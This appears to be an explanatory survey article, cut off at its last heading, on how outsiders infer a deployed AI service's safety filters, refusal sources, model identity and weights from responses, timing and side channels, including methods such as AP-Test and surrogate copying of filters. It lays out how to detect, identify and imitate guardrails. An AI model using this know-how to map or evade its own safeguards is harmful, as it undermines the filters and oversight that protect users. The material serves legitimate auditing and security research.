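# What input filters and response patterns reveal about an AI model's architecture and weights

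## How a deployed model gives information away

Companies that build large AI models rarely release copies of their best ones. They run the models on their own servers, and customers send text or images through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). These customers have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see responses but cannot see the code or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A query is one input together with its response.

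A deployed AI service includes more than the model. Filters screen its inputs and outputs, other code fits the input to the size the model accepts, and each of these parts can leave traces in the response. Researchers have used these traces to work out which safety filter a service runs, how its model splits text and, in restricted cases, some of the model's weights.

### What one request passes through

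When a customer sends a few paragraphs to be summarized, the service checks the account before anything reads the text. It checks that the key is valid, that the account has credit, and that too many requests haven't arrived in the last minute. If a check fails, the service returns an error code. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's API documentation for its Claude models, explains that rate limits and server errors are returned as errors, while a safety refusal is returned as a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal.

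Next comes the input filter. A filter is any component that blocks, changes or reroutes an input or an output, and people usually call it a guardrail when its purpose is safety. Many filters are small AI models in their own right. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the arrangement at Amazon's cloud business: the service checks the input against all the configured policies at once, and if the guardrail intervenes, the service discards the model's work and returns a preset message. The outsider sees that canned message. (A model can also refuse in its own words, and Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, worked out how to tell the two apart.)

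If the input gets through, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units a language model processes. The service then drops any tokens beyond the context window, the most the model can take in at once. An outsider can notice this because the model can no longer answer a question about a sentence at the start of a very long input. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this effect to recover the entire vocabulary of GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model.

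The model produces its answer one token at a time. An outsider can read the text and measure how long the first token takes and how quickly the rest follow. Some services also return the probability the model gave each token.

Last, an output filter checks the answer. Amazon's version passes it on unchanged, masks sensitive details, or replaces it with another preset message. If a service streams the answer as the model writes it, the filter may stop it partway, which also shows the outsider how far the answer got. Some services also attach labels. Microsoft's filter for its cloud models covers four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, and it labels even content it classifies as safe.

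### A switch to a weaker model

A filter can also send a request to a different model instead of blocking it. Anthropic launched the language model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier fired, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions and promised to inform users whenever it happened. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the apps switched models automatically and told the user which one had answered, while the API by default blocked the request and returned a reason with a category.

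One safeguard, though, deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier AI models without notifying users. Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers were protesting within hours of the release, and that Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic added that robustness takes time, whereas an invisible safeguard could target fewer requests and ship quickly with very few false positives.

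Even if the notice is hidden, someone with enough queries and a good set of test questions could probably detect the switch, because the answers are weaker. Hiding the notice makes the switch harder to detect for everyone, including honest users.

API responses now include more detail about refusals. When Anthropic introduced refusals of this kind with its Claude 4 models, developers learned only that a classifier had intervened. The current API names one of five policy areas (cyber, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms) or leaves the field empty. A developer can also have the API retry a declined request on another model within the same call, and the response then names the model that answered. The developer's app might hide that name from its users, but the retry would still affect the response time because, as Anthropic notes,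 the wait for the first output includes the declined attempt.

### Side channels, with and without a probe

Security researchers call a leak like that delay a side channel, meaning that information escapes through the implementation or deployment of a system rather than through its intended answer. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher can be sound in theory while the chip that runs it reveals the key through its power use, or the server around it reveals secrets through its error messages.

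Debenedetti and colleagues applied the error-message kind of side channel to machine learning. By their definition, a system has a privacy side channel when an attacker can probe the components around the model and learn significantly more about the training data, or about other users' queries, than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. Any model leaks something through its answers, and the side channel is the additional leakage from the filters and preprocessors. These system-level attacks require only black-box access, without physical access or fine-grained measurement. One of them exploited a filter that compares queries across users, and revealed what other users had asked. All of this work targeted private data, but by the same reasoning a block message or a truncated input can reveal information about the filter or the tokenizer.

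Debenedetti and colleagues list timing among the physical signals, but anyone with a network connection can measure a delay, so timing falls between the system-level and physical categories. In *AIRAVATA*, Duddu and Rao (2019) sort attackers by their level of access. They assign timing to the weakest attacker, who has only the API, and power, memory and cache measurements to attackers with access to the hardware.

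Physical side channels can reveal more about a model, but the attacker has to get close to the machine or run programs on it, which an ordinary customer with an API key can't do. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, took measurements from microcontrollers while they ran small neural networks, and recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's summed input into its output) and the weights. To find a weight, the attacker works out what the chip would compute from a known input for each value the weight might have, predicts the power this would draw, and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. Large models on modern graphics processors are much harder to attack. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, held an electromagnetic probe to a small Nvidia board and extracted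 weights from its Tensor Cores, the circuits that speed up matrix multiplication. They also picked up signs of a Llama language model's weights from 100 cm away, through glass. The Llama result took two million recordings and assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum, and Horvath and colleagues consider it not yet practical to exploit. Extracting every layer of a model is also still impractical. In shared data centers, an attacker can sometimes do without a probe by renting time on the same machine and observing its caches or the delays when a graphics processor switches between customers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) surveys such cases.

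### What an outsider might be after

A deployed system has three separate secrets: which filter product it uses and which inputs that filter stops, the architecture of the model behind the filter, and the model's weights. The architecture is the model's design, including the types, number and sizes of its layers, its tokenizer and its context window.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted partners, has the same weights as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. Mapping every classifier around Fable 5 would therefore reveal a good deal about how the two products differ but nothing about their shared weights. Some requests to Fable 5 are also rerouted to another model, so an outsider who asks it about malware may well be studying a reply from Opus 4.8. Filters also change independently of the weights. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after suspending access in June, it added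 a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often, which would have made any earlier map of the filter out of date.

Success also comes in grades. The lowest is identification, which means picking the right model from a list of known candidates. *AdaptPrint* (2026) compares a service's responses with those of the candidates and ranks the candidates by similarity. The top candidate was correct for almost all the models in its tests, and the method can also report that no candidate fits. Imitation doesn't require a list of candidates. The outsider trains a surrogate, a model that imitates the original from its observed responses, and measures its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. A surrogate with high fidelity can still have a quite different design from the original. Exact recovery means getting the secret itself, such as the actual weights.

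These grades fit some targets better than others. An architecture is a fairly short list of facts, so an outsider tends to collect it fact by fact, and "imitating" one means little. Duddu and Rao think an attacker is unlikely to recover a whole network exactly, even by combining several methods. Attacks that infer the design make errors, and training is partly random, so even a copy with the right design behaves somewhat differently. This is a good argument about copies made by training, but it applies less to methods that treat the weights as unknowns and solve for them.

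If a service runs a model whose weights are publicly available, anyone who identifies the model can download all of its weights.

Attackers, auditors and competitors can all use this information. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Peering Behind the Shield* that someone who knows which guardrail a system uses can design attacks for it. They also mention auditing, and an auditor may well need to check that the filter a company advertises is really running. The researchers who objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard made the related complaint that they could not tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. Knowledge of the architecture helps competitors, and it can also help settle licensing questions because, as Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, a recovered tokenizer can show whether one model uses another's.

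Stealing a model's weights saves the cost of training and lets the thief run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's assessment of its model Mythos 5 lists weight theft as one way a determined and well-resourced state could gain access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards. A commercial rival may settle for distillation, which copies a model's behavior without taking its weights.

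### How many queries it takes

Simple counting puts a floor under the number of queries. Suppose that on each query the outsider can tell k different outcomes apart. If the response is a hard label, meaning just "block" or "allow" with no score, k is 2. After n queries there are at most k^n different records of what happened. This holds even if the outsider adapts each query to the earlier responses, because those responses are already part of the record. Two secrets that produce the same record look identical from outside, so n queries can separate at most k^n possibilities. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and separating M equally likely possibilities takes log2(M) of them. Taking the logarithm of k^n gives the limit:

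n queries carry at most n · log2(k) bits.

Suppose a service runs one of 16 filters, all equally likely. A short list is realistic because, as Debenedetti and colleagues observe, many such components have only a few standard implementations. Since log2(16) = 4, an outsider needs at least 4 yes-or-no answers on average to identify the filter. Reaching that minimum requires inputs that halve the list each time, starting with one that exactly 8 of the 16 filters block. If each input singles out just one filter, the outsider needs about 8.4 queries on average. Prior knowledge reduces the information needed. If one filter has half the market and the other 15 share the rest equally, the outsider is missing only about 2.95 bits at the start, rather than 4.

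A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits. If those weights could have any values, an outsider who gets only yes-or-no answers would need at least 112 billion queries to determine them, or about three and a half years at a thousand queries per second. Even that minimum assumes that every query splits the remaining possibilities exactly in half.

Real services often return more than yes or no. A request to Anthropic currently either goes through or is refused. A refusal has one of six category values (five names, or none) and can come before any output or partway through. That makes 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 outcomes, which carry at most 3.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for a bare "refused" or "answered". If a response gives one of Microsoft's four severity levels for each of the four categories, there are 4^4 = 256 combinations, or 8 bits. An outsider who can also distinguish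 eight lengths of delay gains up to 3 more bits. Such a side channel makes k in the formula larger than the operator intended.

These are upper limits, and a typical query reveals much less. A yes-or-no outcome that is the same 95% of the time carries less than 0.3 bits of information on average.

Scores and text greatly raise the limit on how much a reply can reveal. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a reply of a hundred tokens can carry about 1,560. The figure of 112 billion bits also assumes that the weights are arbitrary, which trained weights are not. Horvath and colleagues found that the weights in the first layer of their Llama model lie in a range with only 5,106 possible values, so each takes about 12.3 bits instead of 16. Many products consist of a public model plus a small set of weights from later fine-tuning, and an outsider who has the public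 part only needs to find the rest. If the product is an unmodified public model, the outsider needs only the few bits that identify it in a list of public models.

The weight-counting bound mostly doesn't apply to imitation. A surrogate has to match the original's outputs on the inputs people care about, and it can do that with entirely different weights. If an outsider starts from a capable model, that model also already contains much of the needed knowledge. A usable copy may therefore take far fewer than 112 billion queries, but the formula can't be used to estimate how many.

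If anything, the lower bound on queries understates the difficulty of exact recovery. It leaves out the work of finding queries that split the possibilities evenly and the computation needed to turn responses back into weights. With 16 possible filters, an outsider can list them all and look for inputs on which they disagree. The possible settings of 7 billion weights are too numerous to list, so an attack on them has to exploit some regularity in how the network computes its answers.

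## Telling which component refused, and identifying it

A customer who receives "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" can't tell from the wording which component refused. The sentence may be the preset message of an input filter or an output filter, or the model may have written it because its developer trained it to decline such requests. All three can arrive with the same status code as an ordinary reply.

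A service can also have several filters that belong to different companies. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested defenses around commercial models. On one set of test prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned empty responses 82–93% of the time whether or not they added their own defense, and they attributed this to a filter in Anthropic's API.

Some refusals are easy to attribute to a component. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. In 2% of cases, an API error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. In another 77%, the reply was a message that didn't comply. The model most likely wrote those messages, but their wording alone doesn't prove it.

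Whether the filter or the model refused a request matters to anyone who tests or pays for the filter. A company may credit the filter it bought for blocking harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway.

### Comparing ordinary traffic with flagged traffic

Hackett and Garraghan's method requires no knowledge of the service. They compare its behavior on prompts that nothing should block with its behavior on prompts that a filter probably will. Ten harmless prompts give a baseline. Three more sets of ten cover prompt injection (planted instructions meant to hijack the model), jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and toxic language. They designed these three sets to set off a filter without giving the model much reason to refuse by itself, because if the model refused the same prompts, a change in behavior would not show which component had refused.

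They look for changes in three kinds of signal:

- HTTP signals come from the protocol that carries web requests. A block may change the status code, add a header or alter the structure of the response body.
- Lexical signals are in the text, such as explicit blocking language or the same canned sentence again and again.
- Timing signals are the total response time and the estimated time per token. A filter that blocks a request before the model starts saves all the time the model would have spent writing. (Timing can also hint at the model's architecture, which is a separate use of it.)

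Hackett and Garraghan use Fisher's exact test for categorical signals such as status codes. Suppose ten harmless prompts all return code 200 and ten suspicious ones all return code 403. There are 184,756 ways to distribute ten 403s over twenty requests, and only two of them separate the groups completely. If the code were unrelated to the type of prompt, the chance of a complete separation would be about 1 in 92,000. If only seven of the suspicious prompts and none of the harmless ones returned 403, the chance of a split that uneven would be about 1 in 320.

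Hackett and Garraghan use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities such as response time. At each possible duration, the test compares the share of harmless prompts answered within that time with the share of suspicious ones, then takes the largest gap. A gap of 1 means that every response in one group was faster than any in the other. Since the size of the gap doesn't show which group was faster, they also check its direction. More error codes or shorter total times for the suspicious prompts point to a block.

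They tested this method on nine filters, each set up with six ways of announcing a block, in front of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for a total of 162 configurations. The method detected the filter in all of them and raised no false alarms on the unprotected controls. HTTP signals alone detected 67% of the filters, since some blocks leave the HTTP layer unchanged. A language model that judged the response texts detected 86%, but also wrongly reported a filter in 33% of the controls. If each of the three models served as a control once, that 33% is a single mistake, and the full method's lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than its 162 detections.

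Timing was the least reliable signal, because an unprotected model sometimes gives a malicious prompt a shorter reply, which looks as if a filter had blocked the prompt.

Detecting that a filter exists is easier than attributing a particular refusal to it. To attribute refusals, Hackett and Garraghan record the combination of signals that accompanied blocks on the target service, then look for the same combination in new responses. On 100 new prompts, this separated filter blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%, and did so perfectly for five of the nine filters.

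F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported blocks that really were blocks, and recall is the share of real blocks that the method reported. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A method's F1 score depends on what share of the refusals are filter blocks. With 50 blocks among 100 refusals, an F1 of 98% could mean that the method missed one block and mislabeled one model refusal as a block. If a method with the same 2% error rates is used on a service where the filter produces only 10 of every 1,000 refusals, it will label about 10 real blocks and 20 model refusals as blocks, and its F1 will drop to about 50%.

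Comparing results across the three sets of prompts also shows roughly what a filter is for. The categories that Hackett and Garraghan recovered broadly matched what the vendors advertise, apart from a weak extra signal from a classifier sold for detecting prompt injection, which also reacted to some jailbreaks. These inferences all rely on blocks looking different from the model's own refusals, so a service that made all refusals look the same would remove much of the evidence.

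### How much of the refusing the filter does

Zhang and colleagues measured the same split between filter and model refusals, but ran the filters themselves. They therefore knew the exact sentence each filter returned when it blocked a prompt, and could count blocks by exact match. Looser matching would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so no prompt can be counted twice. The filter's share of refusals is the number of prompts it blocked divided by the total refused by either the filter or the model.

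The main comparison placed WildGuard, an open-source text filter, in front of two models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition used 100 harmful prompts. The filter's share of refusals depended almost entirely on what it could read.

| What the filter read | Filter blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
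| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 0% occurs because WildGuard has no image input. It also let through 200 harmless image requests, so it made the same decision in that channel regardless of content. The 41–45% is the realistic figure for disguised text, and it means the filter contributed the smaller share of the refusals. The 99% can't occur in a deployed system. It arises when an evaluator gives the filter the plain request that the attacker had hidden, and Zhang and colleagues found that common evaluation code makes this easy to do by accident.

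They chose this analysis only after collecting the data, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they then registered predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and the predictions held.

The total number of refusals can hide whether the filter or the model refused. When requests were sent as images, InternVL3 with an image-reading filter refused all 100, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. With a text-only filter, the system refused 91 of 100, and the filter produced none of them. An outsider who tested the second system only with images would have seen no filter blocks and might have concluded that it had no filter. A negative result therefore applies only to the kinds of input tested.

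Correctly attributing a refusal to the filter doesn't show how much the filter reduces harmful answers. WildGuard blocked the same 100 harmful plain-text requests for both Pixtral and InternVL3. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 45% to zero on Pixtral, but only from 5% to zero on InternVL3, because InternVL3 already refused 96 of the 100 without the filter. An outsider can't switch off the filter to see what the model would have done with a blocked request.

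An observer also can't tell from responses alone whether a filter never received some content or received it and let it pass. Zhang and colleagues could tell for the text-only filters because they ran those filters themselves and knew what went in. They don't claim to know this about filters on other companies' servers, where an extra component might, for example, convert images to text first.

What counts as a refusal is also somewhat unclear. Zhang and colleagues used one automated judge to detect harmful answers and another to detect refusals, and 5.2% of 5,000 responses triggered both. Li and colleagues likewise found models that announced a refusal and then complied.

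### Naming the filter

Once outsiders know that a filter is present, they can try to identify the product. AP-Test, a method Yang and colleagues published in the 2026 Findings of the ACL, does this using false alarms. Every filter wrongly flags some harmless text, but which text it flags varies by filter, so an input that only one product flags can identify that product.

AP-Test creates such inputs by adding a 32-token string to the front of a simple, harmless question. It searches for a string that would make the candidate filter flag the combined text as unsafe while a separate hate-speech classifier still rates it harmless. That classifier stands in for all other filters and for the model's own safety training. Yang and colleagues did this for 50 questions per candidate.

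The harmless question was essential for telling filters apart. Without it, systems with other filters also refused inputs made for LlamaGuard3, one of Meta's open filters. LlamaGuard3's predecessor, LlamaGuard, refused 98% of them, while LlamaGuard3 itself refused 92%. With the question, LlamaGuard3 still refused most of the inputs, and the other filters refused at most 4%.

A filter can sit on either side of the model, so there are two tests. For the input test, the outsider sends the inputs and counts refusals. An output filter reads only what the model writes, so for the output test the outsider asks the model to repeat the text. The output test is harder because it depends on how accurately the model copies a string of near-gibberish.

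A match score turns the counts into a decision. Let r be the share of inputs that the service refuses, and r_t the share that the candidate filter refuses when Yang and colleagues query it directly. With the setting they used, the score is

match score = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)².

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. Because of the square, the service has to refuse at least 71% as often as the candidate does.

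The four candidates were WildGuard, LlamaGuard, LlamaGuard2 and LlamaGuard3. Yang and colleagues built 11 test systems on Llama 3.1 and 11 on GPT-4o. For each model, one system had no filter and the other ten each had a different filter. For every candidate, both tests correctly classified all 22 systems and another 36 that combined various input and output filters. The system that came closest to being misclassified had LlamaGuard3 and scored 0.44 in an output test on inputs made for LlamaGuard2. The square root of that score is about two thirds, which means the system refused about two thirds as often as LlamaGuard2 would have.

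Telling apart five equally likely cases (one of four filters, or none of them) takes at least 2.3 bits, by the counting argument. AP-Test uses up to 400 queries (50 inputs for each of four candidates in each of two tests), which is far above the minimum but still a small number.

The perfect scores hold for a closed list. Each test asks whether one particular candidate is present, and making the inputs requires that candidate's weights. That leaves out the filters that large providers build and keep to themselves. Yang and colleagues also exclude rule-based filters and moderation through a specially instructed general model, and call the identification of a fully proprietary filter a harder and separate problem. (An outsider could try to train a copy of such a filter from its decisions, but that is a different method.)

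A filter that isn't among AP-Test's candidates should match none of them, so AP-Test alone can't distinguish this case from a service with no filter. Hackett and Garraghan's method could, since it doesn't need a list of candidates. AP-Test could also report false matches, because its match score measures only whether the service refuses at least as often as the candidate. A service that refused every odd-looking input would score 1 for all four candidates. Someone using AP-Test would want to check first that the service accepts other strange but harmless text.

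Nvidia's two Aegis filters, which are fine-tuned versions of LlamaGuard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on inputs made for LlamaGuard. Yang and colleagues count this as a success because they aim to find a filter "or its derivative". A match therefore identifies a family of filters, but not which member is running. The 0.81 suggests that fine-tuning weakens the match, but two derivatives are too few to show how much retraining would lower a filter's score below 0.5.

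### Naming the model from its refusals

Models differ in how they refuse as well as in what they refuse. Li and colleagues classified the refusals of their 16 models by the reason given and by features such as apologies and offers of an alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason at all in 92% of its own, and like the two Llama 3.1 models it often fell back on a near-fixed template. (This is the hardest case for the lexical signals above, because a model that always refuses in the same words looks a lot like a filter.)

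How often a model apologizes when it refuses roughly indicates its age. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 that had fallen to 0–4%. If a service claims to run a recent model from either company but keeps apologizing when it refuses, the refusals may come from an older model or a canned message.

These habits are stable. When Li and colleagues collected responses again from 13 of the models, the rate of each feature moved by an average of only 3.4 percentage points. But the small and large Llama 3.1 models differed by 2.4 points, less than the change between collections. So refusal style can probably distinguish developers and model generations, but it will often fail to distinguish two sizes of the same model. Li and colleagues didn't build a test to identify models this way, so we don't know how accurate one would be.

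Refusals identify a model far more reliably when the investigator has access to its internals. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) takes a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, and subtracts one from the other. This gives a direction that represents refusal inside that model. Fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a model largely keep this direction, while independently trained models have nearly unrelated ones. The method matched all 76 derivatives tested to the correct base family out of six. An API customer can't use it, because the service returns text and not activations.

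### Naming the model from its other answers

Refusals are an awkward way for an outsider to identify a model, since a filter may have written them. Harmless questions avoid this problem. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests for, say, a color or a smell. Most models give the same few answers, but each also gives some unusual answers and tends to repeat them. One model might keep saying "petrichor", for example, where the others say "lavender".

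Parikh first asks every candidate each question several times and counts the answers. To identify an unknown model, he computes how probable its answers would be under each candidate's counts. If a candidate gave an answer n times in N samples, and V is the number of distinct answers to that question across all models plus one, the estimated probability is

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V).

The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a candidate out. Parikh adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all questions and picks the candidate with the highest total. Suppose one candidate answered "petrichor" in five of six samples, another never did, and V is 20. The word's probability is 0.64 for the first candidate and 0.0125 for the second, so this one answer favors the first by a factor of 51.

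Among 94 models, five answers identified the exact model 28% of the time, ten answers 55%, and forty answers 92.5%, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Forty answers identified the model's family 96% of the time. Answers to the full set of 96 questions were enough to identify all ten models that a different provider hosted under code names.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identify a target's base model from ordinary conversations, without special questions. A "detective" model talks with the target, and a classifier trained on word choice, character sequences and punctuation picks the base model from only six candidates with 98% accuracy. Training took about a thousand labeled conversations for each pairing of a model with a system prompt (the operator's instructions placed before a conversation).

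White and colleagues' other method needs no list of candidates. It scores how likely two conversations are to come from the same model with the same system prompt, even when the prompt was not in its training data. They measure its performance by AUC, the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.77 with a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per target. On five real airline chatbots, it was 0.927. The method can detect that a service has changed its model or system prompt, but it does not identify either.

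### What disturbs an identification

System prompts are the most common disturbance, and the outsider usually can't see them. In Parikh's tests on 14 models, a generic one-line prompt or an invented persona lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Asking more questions made up for most of the loss, and with 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was still 91–94%. Other methods may be more fragile. Parikh cites work by Chen and colleagues in which one sentence about tone cut the detection of cloned models on short structured outputs from 0.978 to 0.547.

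*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that when a conversation switches models partway through, the new model can take on the previous model's fingerprint from the earlier text, so a classifier that reads only the replies misses the switch. This could happen when Anthropic reroutes a flagged request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, since the weaker model may then be continuing from text that the stronger one wrote. Identification would be more reliable in fresh conversations.

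Noise from shared servers affects methods that rely on exact repetition more than those that count answers over many questions. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports two audits of models on shared endpoints, which were stopped when repeated observations fell far short of reliability standards set in advance. Serving many requests at once can cause that much instability, but nobody could confirm from outside that it was the cause. In Parikh's data, which counted answers, the models' most common answers still matched on 89% of questions after weeks or months.

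A dishonest provider can also spoof the fingerprint of the model it claims to serve, as *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns. The accuracies above all come from tests without such deception, so they are upper estimates for an audit in which the provider tries to mislead the auditor.

Parikh tried his method on a live market. He scored 96 endpoints on OpenRouter that claimed to serve 13 open models, and the audit cost $7.20. Of these, 92 matched their claims. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick served Google's Gemma 4. Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates as a match, the endpoint identified itself as Gemma 4, and its bills showed Gemma 4's token counts. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 behaved like that model with its reasoning turned off. The other two, Mistral's own API for one of its models and an endpoint for a DeepSeek model, matched different candidates on different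 days, and Parikh left them unresolved.

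## Copying a filter from its decisions

AP-Test can't identify a filter that a provider built and kept private. An outsider can still send inputs to such a filter, record which ones it blocks, and train a surrogate to make the same decisions.

The idea predates chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. The models were simple, and the services returned a precise confidence value with each answer. When the attacks used only the predicted labels, some needed up to 100 times as many queries.

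### How surrogate training works

The outsider sends a varied pool of inputs to the filter, records its decision on each, and trains a classifier on the results. This first surrogate will be poor, but it helps the outsider choose which inputs to send next. If the surrogate already predicts correctly that cake recipes get through, training it on another one will barely improve it. Inputs it scores near the cutoff between allowing and blocking are more useful, as are variations on inputs it got wrong. The outsider sends a batch of these, retrains the surrogate, and repeats until the money runs out or the surrogate's agreement with the filter on new inputs stops improving.

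The number of queries needed to copy a filter depends heavily on how they are chosen. Suppose a toy filter blocks every message whose share of capital letters is above some threshold. An outsider who always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it with each answer, so ten queries locate the threshold to within a thousandth. With randomly chosen messages, getting that close takes about two thousand queries on average.

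Real filters weigh many features at once, so a single threshold becomes a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision flips. The outsider has to locate it in many places. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, adapted a method that generates queries close to the boundary and spreads them along it, using only accept-or-reject answers. They assumed that the outsider knows which features the classifier uses, but not what type of classifier it is. That assumption is reasonable for an old spam filter that counts words, but much less so for a filter that is itself a language model and learned its own features.

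Inputs that the outsider never sends can also help. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied a classifier of small color photographs. A surrogate trained in the ordinary way on 250 of the classifier's answers agreed with it on 54% of test images. When the surrogate also learned from a large collection of unlabeled images, partly by training on its own guesses, the same number of answers gave 89% agreement, slightly more than ordinary training achieved with 4,000. Query counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the outsiders started with similar data.

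### Fidelity and accuracy

We can judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which measures its agreement with the original, or by its accuracy, which is the share of inputs it answers correctly, whether or not the original does.

Take 1,000 prompts, each of which a filter should either block or allow, and suppose the original filter gets 900 right. Here are three possible surrogates:

| Surrogate's mistakes | Accuracy | Fidelity |
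|---|---|---|
| The same 100 as the original | 90% | 100% |
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 100 prompts that the original gets right | 90% | 80% |

The surrogate that makes no mistakes is the best choice for filtering prompts, but studying what the original filter does requires the one that repeats its mistakes. Equal accuracy is poor evidence of copying, since the surrogate in the last row is exactly as accurate as the original but disagrees with it on a fifth of the prompts.

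Changing how a copy is trained can make it more accurate but less likely to agree with the original. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) reports a training change that lowered the average classification error of neural-network copies by 7 to 17%, depending on the network, but raised their average disagreement with the original by 4 to 8%.

The original's mistakes are the hardest part to copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that repeated attempts at copying the same model differ mainly on the inputs that the model gets wrong. Fidelity never exceeded the original's accuracy in those experiments, but it can. Jagielski and colleagues reached 93.4% fidelity to a classifier of clothing pictures that was only about 90% accurate. Mistakes are probably harder to copy because they may depend on accidents of the original's training, while correct answers follow patterns that a surrogate could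 learn from many sources.

Accuracy and fidelity diverge even more with language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 replies from a 70-billion-parameter one. They scored fidelity by the similarity of the two models' replies, because free text rarely matches exactly. Training on full replies gave 61.1% accuracy on a set of benchmarks and a similarity of 0.337. An attack that kept only the extracted answers gave nearly the same accuracy (61.05%) but a similarity of only 0.073. Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 left the accuracy of the full-reply surrogate about the same and sharply reduced its similarity to the larger model.

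### Why high agreement can mislead

Any fidelity figure depends on the inputs used to measure it. If a filter blocks 5% of ordinary traffic, a surrogate that never blocks anything has 95% fidelity on that traffic.

A better surrogate can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 test prompts are clear cases and 200 lie near the decision boundary. If the surrogate agrees with the filter on 99.5% of the clear cases but only 60% of the borderline ones, it disagrees on 49 + 80 = 129 prompts. Its overall fidelity is 98.7%, even though it does little better than chance on the prompts where the filter's exact rule matters.

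The surrogate is weakest there because its training data contain the least information about those inputs. Suppose the toy filter let through a message with 30% capitals and blocked one with 34%. Every threshold between the two fits the evidence, and different training runs will produce different ones.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on the clothing pictures, where their surrogates agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures. Agreement fell to 67.1% on pictures they had altered slightly to push the original toward a different answer, and to 60.2% on random pixels. Better data would not have fixed this, because the surrogates already had the original's training pictures. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the same random starting weights and the same order of training examples, so that the only remaining differences came from tiny variations in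 how the graphics processor does arithmetic. Agreement on ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7%.

*AtomEx* (2026) reports a similar weakness in surrogates that copy an image classifier's decisions about single classes, such as whether a picture shows a beagle. Most pictures in the main test were random ones from outside the class, which are easy to reject. When tested against look-alike classes, the surrogates had a balanced accuracy of 82.1%, with a range of 65% to 97%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of a surrogate's agreement with the classifier on pictures the classifier accepts and on pictures it rejects.

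If the original filter returns a probability, counting matching answers discards information. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) instead averages the squared difference between the original's probability and the surrogate's, and notes that the test inputs can differ from those used to fit the surrogate. A useful report on a copied filter would give at least two figures, one for ordinary traffic and one for inputs close to the decision boundary.

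### A spam filter copied from its scores

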